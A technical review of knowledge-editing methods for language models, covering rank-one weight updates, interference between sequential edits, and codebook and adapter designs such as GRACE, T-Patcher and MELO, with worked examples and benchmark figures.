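# Knowledge editing methods that keep each edit separate

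## What a knowledge edit is and what it means to keep edits separate

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Language models learn many facts from their training text, and some are wrong from the start or become wrong as the world changes. Retraining a large model to correct one of them is far too expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to change one answer without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) introduced one of the early methods, which uses an auxiliary network to predict how the model's weights should change.

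Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a model will answer "Seattle". A knowledge edit keeps the subject and the relation but replaces the object, so that the model answers, say, "Paris". This example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editor ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The new fact is deliberately false, so the model is unlikely to have learned it in training. If the model gives the new answer, the edit must be responsible.

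A good edit carries over to reworded questions about the Space Needle without making the model place other Seattle landmarks in France. Several methods do this fairly well for one edit, but problems start with the second. A model in use needs a stream of corrections, and most editors write all of them into the same weight matrices, where later changes overlap earlier ones. After a few hundred edits, nobody can locate a particular correction in the matrices or remove it. The remedy is to keep each edit separate, and what "separate" has to mean depends on how the edits would otherwise mix.

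### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, contains attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this as a lookup:

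FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Each row of K is a key. Its match with the input x gives a coefficient, and the layer's output is the sum of the rows of V, the values, weighted by those coefficients. To test this idea, annotators examined the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 keys sampled from a 16-layer model. They found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as fragments ending in a time range or fragments about television shows. But a typical input activated hundreds of a layer's 4,096 memory cells (key-value pairs), and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual cell. An editor therefore cannot expect to find a fact in one cell and overwrite it.

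ROME uses a coarser version of the picture. Meng and colleagues treat the whole second matrix, W, as a linear memory. The key k is now the full vector of activations that enters W when the model reads the last token of the subject, and the value is the vector Wk that comes out. To decide which layer to edit, they fed factual prompts to GPT-2 XL with noise added to the subject, then restored single internal states to see which ones brought the right answer back. Restoring middle feed-forward states at the subject's last token raised the answer's probability by an average of up to 6.6 percentage points, against 1.6 for attention at the same position. This may be weaker support for the choice of layer than it looks, because edits often work equally well at layers this tracing does not highlight, according to a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that Singh cites in *On Scope Classification and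 Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026). The arithmetic of the edit is the same whichever layer is chosen.

Suppose k is the key for the Space Needle and v is a value that would make the model answer "Paris". A simple change to W that produces v is the rank-one update, which Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give in its plain form:

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

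The vector v − Wk is the residual, the part of the desired output that the layer does not yet produce. Multiplying out gives (W + Δ)k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the edited layer outputs exactly v for the key k. For any other key k′, the output changes by (v − Wk)·(kᵀk′)/(kᵀk), which is the same residual scaled by how far the two keys overlap. The output therefore stays the same for a key at right angles to k, while a key close to k receives much of the change toward "Paris".

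That spillover is partly desirable. A reworded question about the Space Needle produces a slightly different key, and the edit applies to it only because the two keys overlap. In *TANSAR*, a study of additive memories, Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute both generalization to paraphrases and crosstalk between facts to correlation between keys.

ROME itself uses a whitened form of the update, with C⁻¹k in place of the second k:

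Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is the uncentered covariance of the keys that ordinary text produces, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. Dividing by it steers the change away from directions that are heavily used in ordinary text. ROME computes k by averaging the activations for the subject over a set of short random prefixes. It uses gradient descent to find v, an output vector that makes the new object likely while keeping the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was.

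ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), solves one least-squares problem for a whole batch of new keys and values. The problem includes a statistical summary of the old keys to protect existing knowledge. MEMIT calculates the total change needed at the last of several middle layers, then updates those layers in order, with each supplying an equal share of the change still needed.

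### How researchers score an edit

Nearly every paper uses three measures, and *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives their usual definitions. Reliability, which some papers call "efficacy", is the share of edits for which the edited model gives the new answer on the prompt used for editing. Generalization is the same share on rewordings of that prompt. Locality, which some papers call "specificity", is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model's output equals the original model's. Under this definition, a wrong answer that stays the same counts as a success, as the formula in *HoReN* (2026), a recent editor, makes explicit.

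Most of the results come from two benchmarks, one of which is zsRE. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a question-answering dataset that attached natural-language questions to relations. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 zsRE records, each containing a factual statement, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact. They considered the locality test too easy. An edit about the Space Needle is unlikely to disturb a randomly chosen fact, because damage shows up first in facts about neighbouring subjects.

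They built CounterFact for that reason. It holds 21,919 false facts, typically with two paraphrases and ten "neighborhood" prompts each. The neighborhood prompts concern other subjects for which the object being replaced is truly correct. For an edit that moves the Space Needle out of Seattle, these would be other things in Seattle. Plain fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-2 XL reached 100% efficacy on CounterFact, but the score on neighborhood prompts fell from 78.1% in the unedited model to 40.4%. With ROME, that score was 75.4%.

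Scores from different papers need careful interpretation. On CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the model assigns a higher probability to the new object than to the old one, even if it would generate something else. The zsRE specificity figure in the ROME paper is accuracy on the unrelated fact, so the unedited GPT-2 XL scores only 24.2%, and an editor that changes nothing would score the same.

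A larger problem is that edits succeed much less often when the model writes freely. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that earlier tests fed the model the correct answer's tokens while it was answering and then cut its output to the length of the correct answer. When they let the model write freely and had another language model judge the result, average success on one set of real questions was 38.5%, where earlier work had reported about 96%. GRACE and WISE, two editors that store edits outside the original weights, lost the most. On Llama-2-7b-chat, GRACE's success rate fell from 98.3% to 1.2% and WISE's from 99.8% to 21.6%, while ROME's fell from 95.5% to 58.5%. According to Yang and colleagues, the main cause was that models edited with GRACE and WISE gave the right answer and then added wrong information.

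Testing one edit at a time hides the mixing. Yao and colleagues note that the default procedure is to make an edit, score the model, and roll the edit back before making the next one. When they left the edits in place, ROME did well up to 10 edits but had degraded by 100. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, Meng and colleagues measured 21.0% efficacy for ROME, applied one fact at a time, and 96.7% for MEMIT.

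### Two edits that overlap

An example with two edits shows what goes wrong. Take a layer with two-dimensional keys and original weights W₀. The first edit is about the Space Needle, with key k₁ = (1, 0), and the second is about another landmark, with key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, so the denominator in the rank-one update is 1. Their overlap k₁ᵀk₂ is 0.6. Let r₁ = v₁ − W₀k₁ and r₂ = v₂ − W₀k₂ be the changes to the original layer's output that the two edits need.

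The first update, r₁k₁ᵀ, gives the Space Needle its new value but also shifts the output for the second landmark by 0.6·r₁. The second edit starts from that shifted output, so its residual is v₂ − (W₀k₂ + 0.6·r₁) = r₂ − 0.6·r₁, and its update is (r₂ − 0.6·r₁)k₂ᵀ. This update corrects the second landmark, but because k₁ and k₂ overlap, it also shifts the Space Needle's output by 0.6·(r₂ − 0.6·r₁), and the first edit is no longer exact.

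Suppose someone then wants to remove the first edit and has kept a record of it. Subtracting r₁k₁ᵀ leaves W₀ + (r₂ − 0.6·r₁)k₂ᵀ. The output for the second landmark is now v₂ − 0.6·r₁ instead of v₂, even though the second edit hasn't changed. That edit included the −0.6·r₁ term to cancel the first edit's effect on this output, and removing the first edit leaves the term with nothing to cancel.

The table shows the change from the original output at each key. The numbers in brackets are for a single output coordinate with r₁ = 10 and r₂ = 5.

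| Updates in the layer | Change at k₁ | Change at k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First edit only | r₁ (10) | 0.6·r₁ (6) |
| Both edits, in order | 0.64·r₁ + 0.6·r₂ (9.4) | r₂ (5) |
| Both, then the first subtracted | 0.6·r₂ − 0.36·r₁ (−0.6) | r₂ − 0.6·r₁ (−1) |
| Second edit only, applied to W₀ | 0.6·r₂ (3) | r₂ (5) |

The second edit needed a change of 5 and ends up with −1. Subtracting the second update first would have restored the earlier weights exactly, so an editor that logs its updates can always undo the most recent one. To remove an older edit cleanly, it has to return to W₀ and replay all the other edits, computing a new residual for each. Errors of this kind accumulate over a long stream of edits. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derive this result for ROME's whitened update in *Knowledge in Superposition*.

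### Attribution, isolation and exact removal

The example separates three things that "keeping edits apart" might mean.

Attribution means identifying which stored edit produced a given output. In the sequential scheme, the change of 5 at k₂ is the sum of 6 from the first update and −1 from the second. Crediting the larger contribution would attribute an answer about a different landmark to the Space Needle edit. Attribution is even harder without a log of the individual updates, because the combined weight change can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways.

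Isolation means that adding or removing one edit does not change the effects of the others. The sequential scheme does not isolate edits, because adding the second edit changed the effect of the first, and removing the first changed the effect of the second.

Removal is exact if deleting an edit leaves the same model that the stream of edits would have produced without that edit. The removal in the table is not exact, because the third and fourth rows differ. Exact removal assumes there is a record of the edit. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses the different task of undoing an edit that has no record, using only the edited model.

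A small change to the example shows that a method can have one of the three properties without another. Suppose the editor computes both updates from the original weights and adds them, giving W₀ + r₁k₁ᵀ + r₂k₂ᵀ. Subtracting r₁k₁ᵀ leaves exactly the weights that the second edit alone would have produced, so exact removal holds. Isolation fails because the first edit adds 0.6·r₁ to the output at k₂. The second edit is off by that amount while both edits are present, and deleting the first edit removes the error.

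Abdulla and colleagues analyse this kind of memory and prove that deleting an item shifts every other item's output by the deleted value times the overlap of the two keys. In their simulated memory of 1,024 items with topic-like clusters, a deletion shifted the median neighbour's output by 1.8% and the most similar neighbour's by 16.1% on average. No neighbour's final answer changed, so a deletion can alter other items' output vectors without altering their answers.

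Attribution in the same memory can be exact and still nearly useless. The output is a sum with one term per stored edit, so each edit's contribution is known exactly. But with 10,000 stored items and an average key cosine of 0.04, the term for a perfectly matching edit makes up only about 1/401 of the total magnitude. Abdulla and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a short list of candidates instead of the whole memory.

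Solving for both edits at once gives the opposite result. Without its term for old knowledge, MEMIT's least-squares problem gives the combined update r₁(1, −0.75) + r₂(0, 1.25) for the two keys, where each bracket is a row. Multiplying (1, −0.75) by k₂ gives zero, as does multiplying (0, 1.25) by k₁, so both edits are exact and neither affects the other. Deleting the first term leaves the output at k₂ correct, which satisfies isolation, at least on the two edited prompts. But exact removal fails, because a stream containing only the second edit would have produced r₂(0.6, 0.8) instead of r₂(0, 1.25), and the two matrices behave differently on other prompts.

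Storing edits outside the weights makes exact removal much easier, but it does not ensure that a method passes the other two tests. In Singh's editor, INLAY, each edit is a row in a table beside a frozen model. Deleting the row deletes the edit, and when no row applies to a prompt, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the original model's. Edits can still interfere in the scope decision, the choice of whether a stored edit applies to a prompt and which one. INLAY applies a row only if it beats the runner-up by some margin, so a new row with a similar key could narrow the margin and stop an older edit from being applied. Singh's conclusion that the edits cannot interfere because they are physically separate therefore seems too strong. Attribution has a similar limit, because a table can correctly report which row it used even when that row is the wrong one.

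### Four families of design

Methods that try to keep edits separate fall into four families. A codebook, as in GRACE, is a table of keys, values and radii beside a frozen layer. When a prompt's activation falls within a key's radius, that key's value replaces the layer's output. Adapter-based editors write each edit into its own LoRA adapter, a small low-rank weight update that can be switched on separately. *LadderEdit* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as isolated storage that grows in proportion to the number of edits. A side memory, as in WISE, is a copy of a layer's weights that holds a group of edits while the original weights stay fixed. Projection methods, such as AlphaEdit, keep a single shared matrix but confine each update to directions that the keys of preserved knowledge do not use. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) extends that protection to the keys of earlier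 edits.

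## From 2022: a codebook of edits beside a frozen layer (GRACE)

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, designed GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) to correct a model's mistakes one at a time while it is in use. For each mistake, the editor gets only the prompt and the right answer. Some earlier editors also needed rewordings of the prompt, a sample of the model's training data or a set of practice edits, but people correcting a model in use often have none of these.

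### What the codebook holds

GRACE attaches its codebook to one layer, which the user picks in advance. Each entry has a key, a value, a radius and a label, which is the answer the edit should produce.

To write the first edit, GRACE runs the prompt through the model and saves the activation vector that enters the chosen layer as the key. The value is a second vector that replaces the layer's output. It starts out random, and gradient descent adjusts it until the rest of the frozen model produces the right answer from it. Hartvigsen and colleagues allowed 100 steps per edit. In models that generate text, the value replaces the layer's output only at the last token of the prompt, while in classifiers it can replace the output at every token.

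ROME would now write this vector into a weight matrix. GRACE instead looks it up when a matching prompt arrives. It takes the prompt's activation h at the chosen layer and finds the nearest key kᵢ by Euclidean distance. The layer's output is then

vᵢ if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ, and f(h) otherwise,

where vᵢ and εᵢ are that key's value and radius, and f is the original layer. A prompt that falls outside the nearest key's radius gets the original model's answer.

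Only one entry can act on a prompt at a time, so the whole change comes from a single value vector, and logging the lookup shows which entry it came from. Hartvigsen and colleagues also built a version that blends 50 memory vectors through an attention mechanism. After 1,000 question-answering edits, this version scored 0.27 on those edits, compared with 0.96 for GRACE. It had fewer trainable parameters than GRACE, about 27,000 compared with 70,000, but enlarging it did not help in early experiments.

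### Adding, expanding and splitting entries

A second edit may land near the first. Before writing it, GRACE measures the distance d from the new activation to the nearest key. It compares d with εᵢ + ε_init, the sum of that key's radius and the starting radius for new entries. One of three things then happens:

- If d is greater than the sum, or the codebook is empty, GRACE adds an entry with radius ε_init.
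- If d is no greater than the sum and the nearest key already produces the new edit's label, GRACE writes no new entry and expands the nearest key's radius.
- If d is no greater than the sum and the labels differ, GRACE splits the space. It writes a new entry and sets both radii to d/2.

Expanding saves storage, and splitting stops two regions with different answers from overlapping. Both operations alter an entry that belongs to an earlier edit.

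Two edits can have the same label but concern different facts. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris has the label "Paris", and so does an edit that moves any other landmark there. If the two edits' activations are close enough, GRACE uses one entry for both.

### How a second edit changes the first

For example, suppose activations are points on a line and the starting radius is 1. If the first edit, which moves the Space Needle to Paris, has its key at 0, it applies to every prompt whose activation is between −1 and 1.

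A second edit moves another landmark to Rome, and its activation is at 1.5. Because the distance of 1.5 is less than 1 + 1 and the labels differ, GRACE splits the space and both radii become 0.75. A reworded Space Needle question at −0.9, which used to get the answer "Paris", now gets "Seattle" again, even though it is on the opposite side of the first key from the new one. Deleting the Rome entry does not bring back the "Paris" answer, because the first radius stays at 0.75. It would still be 1 if the Rome edit had never been made.

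Suppose instead that the second edit also moves the other landmark to Paris. GRACE adds no entry at 1.5. In the paper's pseudocode, the first key's radius grows by ε_init, to 2, while the paper's text describes growth just large enough to cover the new prompt. In both versions the two edits share one entry, so deleting it removes both. Someone who had logged the old radius could remove only the second edit by resetting the radius to 1, provided no later edit had changed the entry. The value vector may have changed too, because Hartvigsen and colleagues describe an edit as either learning a new key-value pair or updating an existing one.

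The table compares these two cases with a second edit that lands far enough away to get an untouched entry of its own.

| Second edit | Codebook after both edits | After deleting the second | If the second had never come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different label, at 1.5 | Keys at 0 and 1.5, both with radius 0.75 | Key at 0, radius 0.75 | Key at 0, radius 1 |
| Same label, at 1.5 | Key at 0, radius 2 | No separate entry to delete | Key at 0, radius 1 |
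| Any label, at 2.5 | Keys at 0 and 2.5, both with radius 1 | Key at 0, radius 1 | Key at 0, radius 1 |

GRACE passes the attribution test at the level of entries, since exactly one entry produces each changed output. When several edits share that entry, the output cannbe traced to a single edit. Isolation fails whenever a split shrinks a neighbouring entry's radius. Removing an edit is exact if GRACE has only added entries, but generally inexact once it has expanded or split the entries involved.

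These conclusions follow from the algorithm; the paper does not report them. It describes edits as easy to undo without affecting the model, which is true of the codebook as a whole because detaching it restores the original model exactly.

To remove one edit exactly, an operator can keep the full stream of prompts and rebuild the codebook without that edit. An edit to GPT2-XL took 0.13 seconds on average in the original experiments, so replaying the 1,392 edits made there would take about three minutes. The replay has to include prompts that never became edits. If the removed edit had already given a reworded question the right answer, GRACE wrote nothing for the rewording, which now needs an edit of its own.

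### Edits that disappear without being deleted

A later edit can also undo an edit that shares another edit's key. In the earlier example, two Paris edits share the key at 0, with radius 2. If a Rome edit is then added at −1, GRACE cuts the key's radius to 0.5, because the new edit is 1 away and has a different label. The second Paris prompt, at 1.5, now lies outside every radius, so the model gives its original answer again.

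Adding an entry can do the same damage without changing any radius. Suppose the second Paris prompt was at 1.9 and the next edit lands at 3.5, far enough from 0 for GRACE to add an entry with radius 1. The prompt is now nearer to the new key than to the old one, but at a distance of 1.6 it is outside the new key's radius. The lookup checks only the nearest key, so the Paris edit is lost again for this prompt, though this time deleting the new entry brings it back.

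Taken literally, the rules also fail when a fact changes twice. Suppose one edit puts the Space Needle in Paris, and a later edit with exactly the same prompt puts it in Rome. The distance between the two keys is zero, so the split sets both radii to zero. An edit applies only when the distance to its key is less than its radius, so neither edit can apply. An implementation would have to treat this case separately.

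Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, measured how often edits disappear under these rules. They tested the codebook that GRACE shares with MELO, an editor that stores LoRA adapters instead of value vectors. Both methods need several paraphrases of each edit in the codebook to generalize well, so the codebook can have more entries than edits.

With 50 edits, the codebook had 269 entries. The rules had shrunk the radius of 21 entries, and 24 items counted as forgotten. With 300 edits, there were 1,554 entries, 268 with reduced radii, and 301 forgotten items. There were more forgotten items than edits, presumably because each paraphrase counts separately. The number of forgotten items grew faster than the codebook, from about 9 per 100 entries to about 19.

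The number of entries the codebook needs depends heavily on the data. In the same study, 1,000 zsRE edits needed only 658 entries because many had similar answers and could be merged, while 300 CounterFact edits needed 1,682. Rizwan and colleagues' own editor, PENME, keeps one entry per edit, partly because, they say, this makes edits easier to remove and update.

*HoReN*, a 2026 successor to GRACE, removes part of the codebook maintenance by using one fixed matching threshold for all entries, so there are no radii to split. An edit that conflicts with an existing entry gets its own entry, and the older one stays unchanged. An edit that matches an existing entry and has the same label still retrains that entry's value, so the two edits still can't be separated. *HoReN* leaves to future work how the model should treat older and newer versions of the same fact.

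### The original experiments

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three models, correcting errors that the models really made and leaving every edit in place.

The first model was a version of T5 with 60 million parameters that answers questions from memory. It had been trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Its 1,000 edits came from zsRE and covered 200 questions in five wordings each.

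The second was a BERT classifier that sorts US Supreme Court opinions by topic. It was trained on cases from 1946 to 1982 and edited using cases from 1991 to 2009, when annotators followed different guidelines. To sharpen the difference, the researchers merged some topics in the training set, for example by relabelling First Amendment cases as Civil Rights.

The third was GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. Annotators had marked the many false sentences in 238 short biographies written by the language model GPT-3. Each edit trained GPT2-XL to continue the biography with the corresponding sentence from Wikipedia. The score is perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, so lower is better.

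The table gives GRACE's results after the last edit. "Original task" means held-out data of the kind each model was trained on, or ordinary web text for GPT2-XL.

| Model and edits | Original task, before and after | Score on past edits | Edits | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, zsRE (F1) | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.96 | 1,000 | 137 |
| BERT, court opinions (accuracy) | 0.99 → 0.81 | 0.82 | 381 | 252 |
| GPT2-XL, biographies (perplexity) | 15.98 → 15.84 | 7.14 | 1,392 | 1,341 |

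Other methods did well on one score and badly on the other. Fine-tuning T5 with periodic retraining on all past edits scored 0.99 on the edits, but its score on Natural Questions fell to 0.27. On the biographies, ROME ended with a perplexity of 103.82 on past edits and 30.28 on web text.

In the BERT experiment, accuracy on cases from 1982 to 1991 fell by 18 percentage points even though no weight had changed, so freezing the weights does not guarantee locality. An entry's value replaces the layer's output for any document inside its radius, including documents the model had already classified correctly.

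Of the three results, GRACE's zsRE result is the weakest for keeping edits separate. GRACE absorbed 863 of the 1,000 edits into existing entries, so they have no key of their own. Hartvigsen and colleagues present the small codebook as a success because its 137 keys average 7.3 edits each. On the court opinions, 129 of 381 edits lack their own key. On the biographies, only 51 of 1,392 do, because nearly every edit has a different sentence as its label and edits with different labels cannot share a key.

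Sharing a key does no harm when it covers different wordings of one question, because someone withdrawing that fact would want all its wordings to go together. In the paper's examples, one key covers five wordings of a question about the war in which Carlos W. Colby fought, and another covers three wordings of a question about Gemma Bosini's voice. But there are only 137 keys for 200 questions, so some keys must cover different questions that happen to have the same answer, and deleting one of those keys withdraws several facts at once.

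Each codebook entry stores the two vectors and a radius, a total of 1,537 numbers for T5, and the 137 entries came to 0.35% of the model's size. In a separate test that built up about 4,500 entries, inference was 1.32 times slower than in the unedited model. The slowdown stayed constant as the codebook grew, because the hardware compares a prompt with all the keys in parallel.

Storing edits separately has another drawback that these scores do not measure. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that changing the model's answer about the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID does not update its answer about the second-to-last one.

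### What the starting radius controls

The main settings a GRACE user has to choose are the layer and the starting radius ε_init. The experiments above used a starting radius of 0.5 for T5 and 1.0 for the other two models. A larger radius makes an edit apply to more rewordings, but also to more unrelated prompts.

In an appendix, Hartvigsen and colleagues passed 1,000 inputs through T5 and, after each edit, checked which codebook key, if any, captured each rewording in a full held-out set. With a starting radius of 0.1, the codebook grew to 547 entries and eventually covered 60% of the rewordings. Larger radii gave smaller codebooks in which each key captured more rewordings. At the largest radii, keys captured more rewordings than a single question had, and Hartvigsen and colleagues link this to the loss of accuracy on the original task.

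The starting radius also determines how separate the edits are. GRACE adds an entry without changing existing ones only when the new activation is farther from the nearest key than that key's radius and the starting radius combined. A small starting radius makes this more likely, so more edits get their own key and fewer splits occur. But at a radius of 0.1, no key covered 40% of rewordings. Raising the radius to cover them makes GRACE absorb and split more often, and both operations make single edits hard to remove.

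The appendix also contains the result that comes closest to measuring isolation, which is how many held-out rewordings each key captured over the run. If the edits were isolated, later edits would not change these numbers. The numbers stayed stable for some keys but varied widely for others as new edits arrived. Hartvigsen and colleagues conclude that the upkeep rules can have "big ripple effects" that depend on the key.

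The choice of layer also matters, because GRACE depends on the model placing rewordings of a question near each other, and some layers do this better than others. In a longer run of 3,000 edits, edits at the second and fourth blocks of T5's encoder generalized well with both a small and a large starting radius, but edits at the sixth block did not generalize at all with the small radius. In later tests on larger models, GRACE's edits rarely generalized, and *HoReN* measured generalization of only 0.01 to 0.06 for GRACE on zsRE.

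### Colliding prompts in a 2026 test

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, found that GRACE lost edits on a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B. They used GRACE as a baseline for their own method, which stores new facts within the rounding error of a compressed model. The test used 507 questions about 291 real facts in eight domains, including drug approvals, lottery draws and rocket launches. Before editing, the model could answer almost none of the questions.

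In the first run, GRACE received every one of the 507 questions as an edit, and Liu and colleagues then asked the same questions again. It answered 91.1% correctly. The model's perplexity on two collections of ordinary text stayed the same to sixteen digits, so the codebook had not disturbed unrelated text. But the errors were concentrated in a few domains:

| Domain | Questions | Answered correctly |
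|---|---|---|
| Drug approvals | 324 | 100% |
| Lottery draws | 99 | 100% |
| Rocket launches | 35 | 34% |
| Formula One races | 28 | 79% |
| Mathematics prizes | 11 | 18% |
| Film | 4 | 100% |
| Science | 4 | 0% |
| News | 2 | 0% |

The percentages for the smallest domains mean little, but the launches account for about half of all failures. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to collisions between keys. Prompts written from one template have similar activations, and a later edit that lands inside an existing key's radius displaces the earlier edit.

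Splitting alone would not have this effect under the published rules. After a split, the earlier prompt is still at distance zero from its own key, so it falls inside any positive radius. An edit becomes vulnerable if GRACE absorbed it into another edit's entry, or if two keys coincide. Absorption is a plausible cause for the Formula One questions, because the 28 races had only five winners. GRACE could first merge races with the same winner and then cut the shared radius when a race with a different winner arrived nearby.

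It does not explain the results on the science and news questions, whose answers were all different within each domain. The keys may have coincided, or gradient descent may never have found a value that produced the right answer, a failure that Hartvigsen and colleagues also mention. Recall figures alone are not enough to tell these causes apart, but a list of the keys and radii after the run could be.

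A second run adds to the doubt. Liu and colleagues gave GRACE only the 108 questions about drug ingredients and again scored it on all 507. Recall fell to 2.0%, which they take as evidence that the codebook never responds to a prompt it has not stored. But the 108 edited questions are 21% of the total, so GRACE must have failed most of them too, even though it had answered essentially all the drug questions in the first run. Missed rewordings cannot explain that, so the setup may have contributed to the failures in both runs.

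## From 2023: one adapter for each edit

GRACE gives every prompt inside an entry's radius the same stored vector. Other methods give each edit its own small trainable module, which computes a change based on the prompt's activations. These modules range from a single neuron to low-rank matrices spread over several layers. Larger modules take more storage, so some designs let edits share them, which makes a single edit harder to remove.

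### One neuron for each mistake

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, used the smallest possible piece. Their editor, T-Patcher, freezes the model and adds one neuron to its last feed-forward layer for each mistake. In the key-value reading of that layer, a neuron is one key and one value, so the new neuron simply adds a term to the old output:

FF′(q) = FF(q) + a·v, where a = Act(q·k + b)

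Here q is the layer's input, Act is its activation function, and k, v and b are the new neuron's key, value and bias. If a is zero, the neuron has no effect. Each wrong label from a classifier counts as one mistake, as does each wrong token from a model that generates text, so a single edit to a text-generating model can add up to five neurons.

Training has to make the neuron activate on the edited prompt and not on other inputs. The model's ordinary training loss adjusts the value until the answer is right, and a second term raises a on the edited prompt. A third term, the memory loss, uses 40,000 saved inputs to the layer, taken from examples the model has already seen, and penalizes the neuron for activating on them. Without the memory loss, only 21% of zsRE edits still worked at the end of a run and the model kept 7% of its accuracy on its own training data, compared with over 98% for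 both when it was included.

These runs averaged about 140 edits to BART, a model with 139 million parameters. The edits also worked on 82% of rewordings. In a longer run of 2,308 edits, 97% of the edits still worked at the end. By then the model had grown by 4.5% and kept 94.8% of its original test accuracy.

The smallest unit that can be removed from T-Patcher is one edit. Deleting the edit's one to five neurons subtracts their terms from the sum and leaves every other neuron unchanged. Neurons from different edits rarely activate on the same input. A neuron's average activation was 6.78 on its own mistake, 0.10 on random examples and 0.00 on the mistakes behind earlier edits.

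Removal is still not exact. T-Patcher trains each neuron on the model as earlier patches have left it, so the neuron may depend on them. Earlier patches also affect which later edits are needed. In the long experiment, the unedited model got 2,766 questions wrong, but T-Patcher needed only 2,308 edits because some patches corrected later questions in advance. Deleting one of those patches could bring back mistakes on questions that never received a patch of their own.

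T-Patcher has no lookup that switches its neurons off, so locality depends on every neuron staying inactive on ordinary text. Locality failed in a later test in *ELDER*, where Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) made 1,000 edits to each of two larger models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B. The average score on eight general tasks, including arithmetic and summarization, fell from 31.2 to 1.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to repeated changes to the model's parameters, but T-Patcher does not change the original parameters. More likely, many of the new neurons responded to unrelated text, as they did in the run without the memory loss.

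### LoRA adapters and MELO's blocks

A LoRA adapter can do more than a neuron, and an editor can switch it off completely. For a frozen weight matrix W with m rows and d columns, the adapted layer computes

h = Wx + (α/r)·BAx

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and α is a fixed scaling constant. The rank r is small, often below ten, so the adapter has far fewer numbers than W. Training starts with B at zero, which means a new adapter changes nothing until it has learned something.

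A single LoRA adapter for all edits has the same problem as a shared weight matrix, because each new edit retrains the weights that store earlier edits. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *MELO* that such an adapter scored only 0.26 on past zsRE edits at the end of a run. Their editor, MELO, divides the adapter into blocks, which is possible because BA is a sum of r terms, each made from one column of B and the matching row of A. MELO gives the first batch of edits the first p columns and rows, the second batch the next p, and so on. Training on one batch changes only that batch's block, and the model uses only one block at a time.

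Each block here holds a batch of edits rather than a single edit, to save space. In T5-small, the 60-million-parameter model used in these tests, a rank-2 block for one layer with 1,024 inputs and 512 outputs contains 2 × (1,024 + 512) = 3,072 numbers. With four adapted layers and 1,000 edits in batches of 100, the total is 4 × 10 × 3,072, or about 0.12 million. A separate block for every edit would bring the total to 12.3 million, about a fifth of the size of the model. GRACE needed 0.51 million numbers for the same 1,000 edits. Batching also raised the editing speed to 2,464 edits per minute, compared with about 48 for GRACE.

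To find the right block, MELO keeps a table of keys at a layer before the adapted ones. Each edit's key is the activation of the prompt's last token, and the table lists the block for that key. Nearby keys with the same answer form a cluster, whose centre is the average of its keys. When a prompt arrives, MELO finds the nearest cluster centre. If the prompt is within that cluster's radius, MELO picks the closest key inside the cluster and loads that key's block. Otherwise the original weights produce the answer.

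MELO adds, expands and splits clusters much as GRACE does its entries, with two differences. An edit that joins a cluster keeps its own key there. When a conflicting edit shrinks a cluster, MELO deletes from the table any earlier edits that now fall outside the cluster. The block is still trained on those edits, but their keys no longer lead to it.

The smallest unit that can be removed from MELO's weights is therefore a batch. Deleting one edit's key leaves its training in the block, mixed with that of up to 99 other edits in the setup above. Deleting the key may not change the answer either. If the edit that moved the Space Needle to Paris shares a cluster with another Paris edit, a question about the Space Needle can still fall within the cluster's radius. MELO would then load the other edit's block, which was also trained to answer "Paris". To rule this out, an operator would have to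 delete the whole cluster, along with any other facts in it.

### How moving centres fetch the wrong block

Unlike GRACE, which leaves a key where the first edit put it, MELO moves a cluster's centre whenever an edit joins the cluster, and this can send an old prompt to the wrong block.

In this example, activations again lie on a line, and the starting radius is 1. The Space Needle edit has its key at 0. A second edit moves another landmark to Paris and has its key at 1.5. It joins the first edit's cluster, so the radius grows to 1.5 and the centre moves to 0.75. A third edit moves a different landmark to Rome and has its key at −1.8. That key is 2.55 from the Paris centre, just far enough to start its own cluster with radius 1.

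Suppose someone now asks a reworded Space Needle question whose activation is at −0.85. The closest key is the Space Needle's, at a distance of 0.85. But MELO compares centres first, and the Rome centre is 0.95 away while the Paris centre is 1.6 away. Since 0.95 is within the Rome cluster's radius, MELO loads the block for the Rome edit. If the Paris centre had stayed at 0, it would have been closer than the Rome centre.

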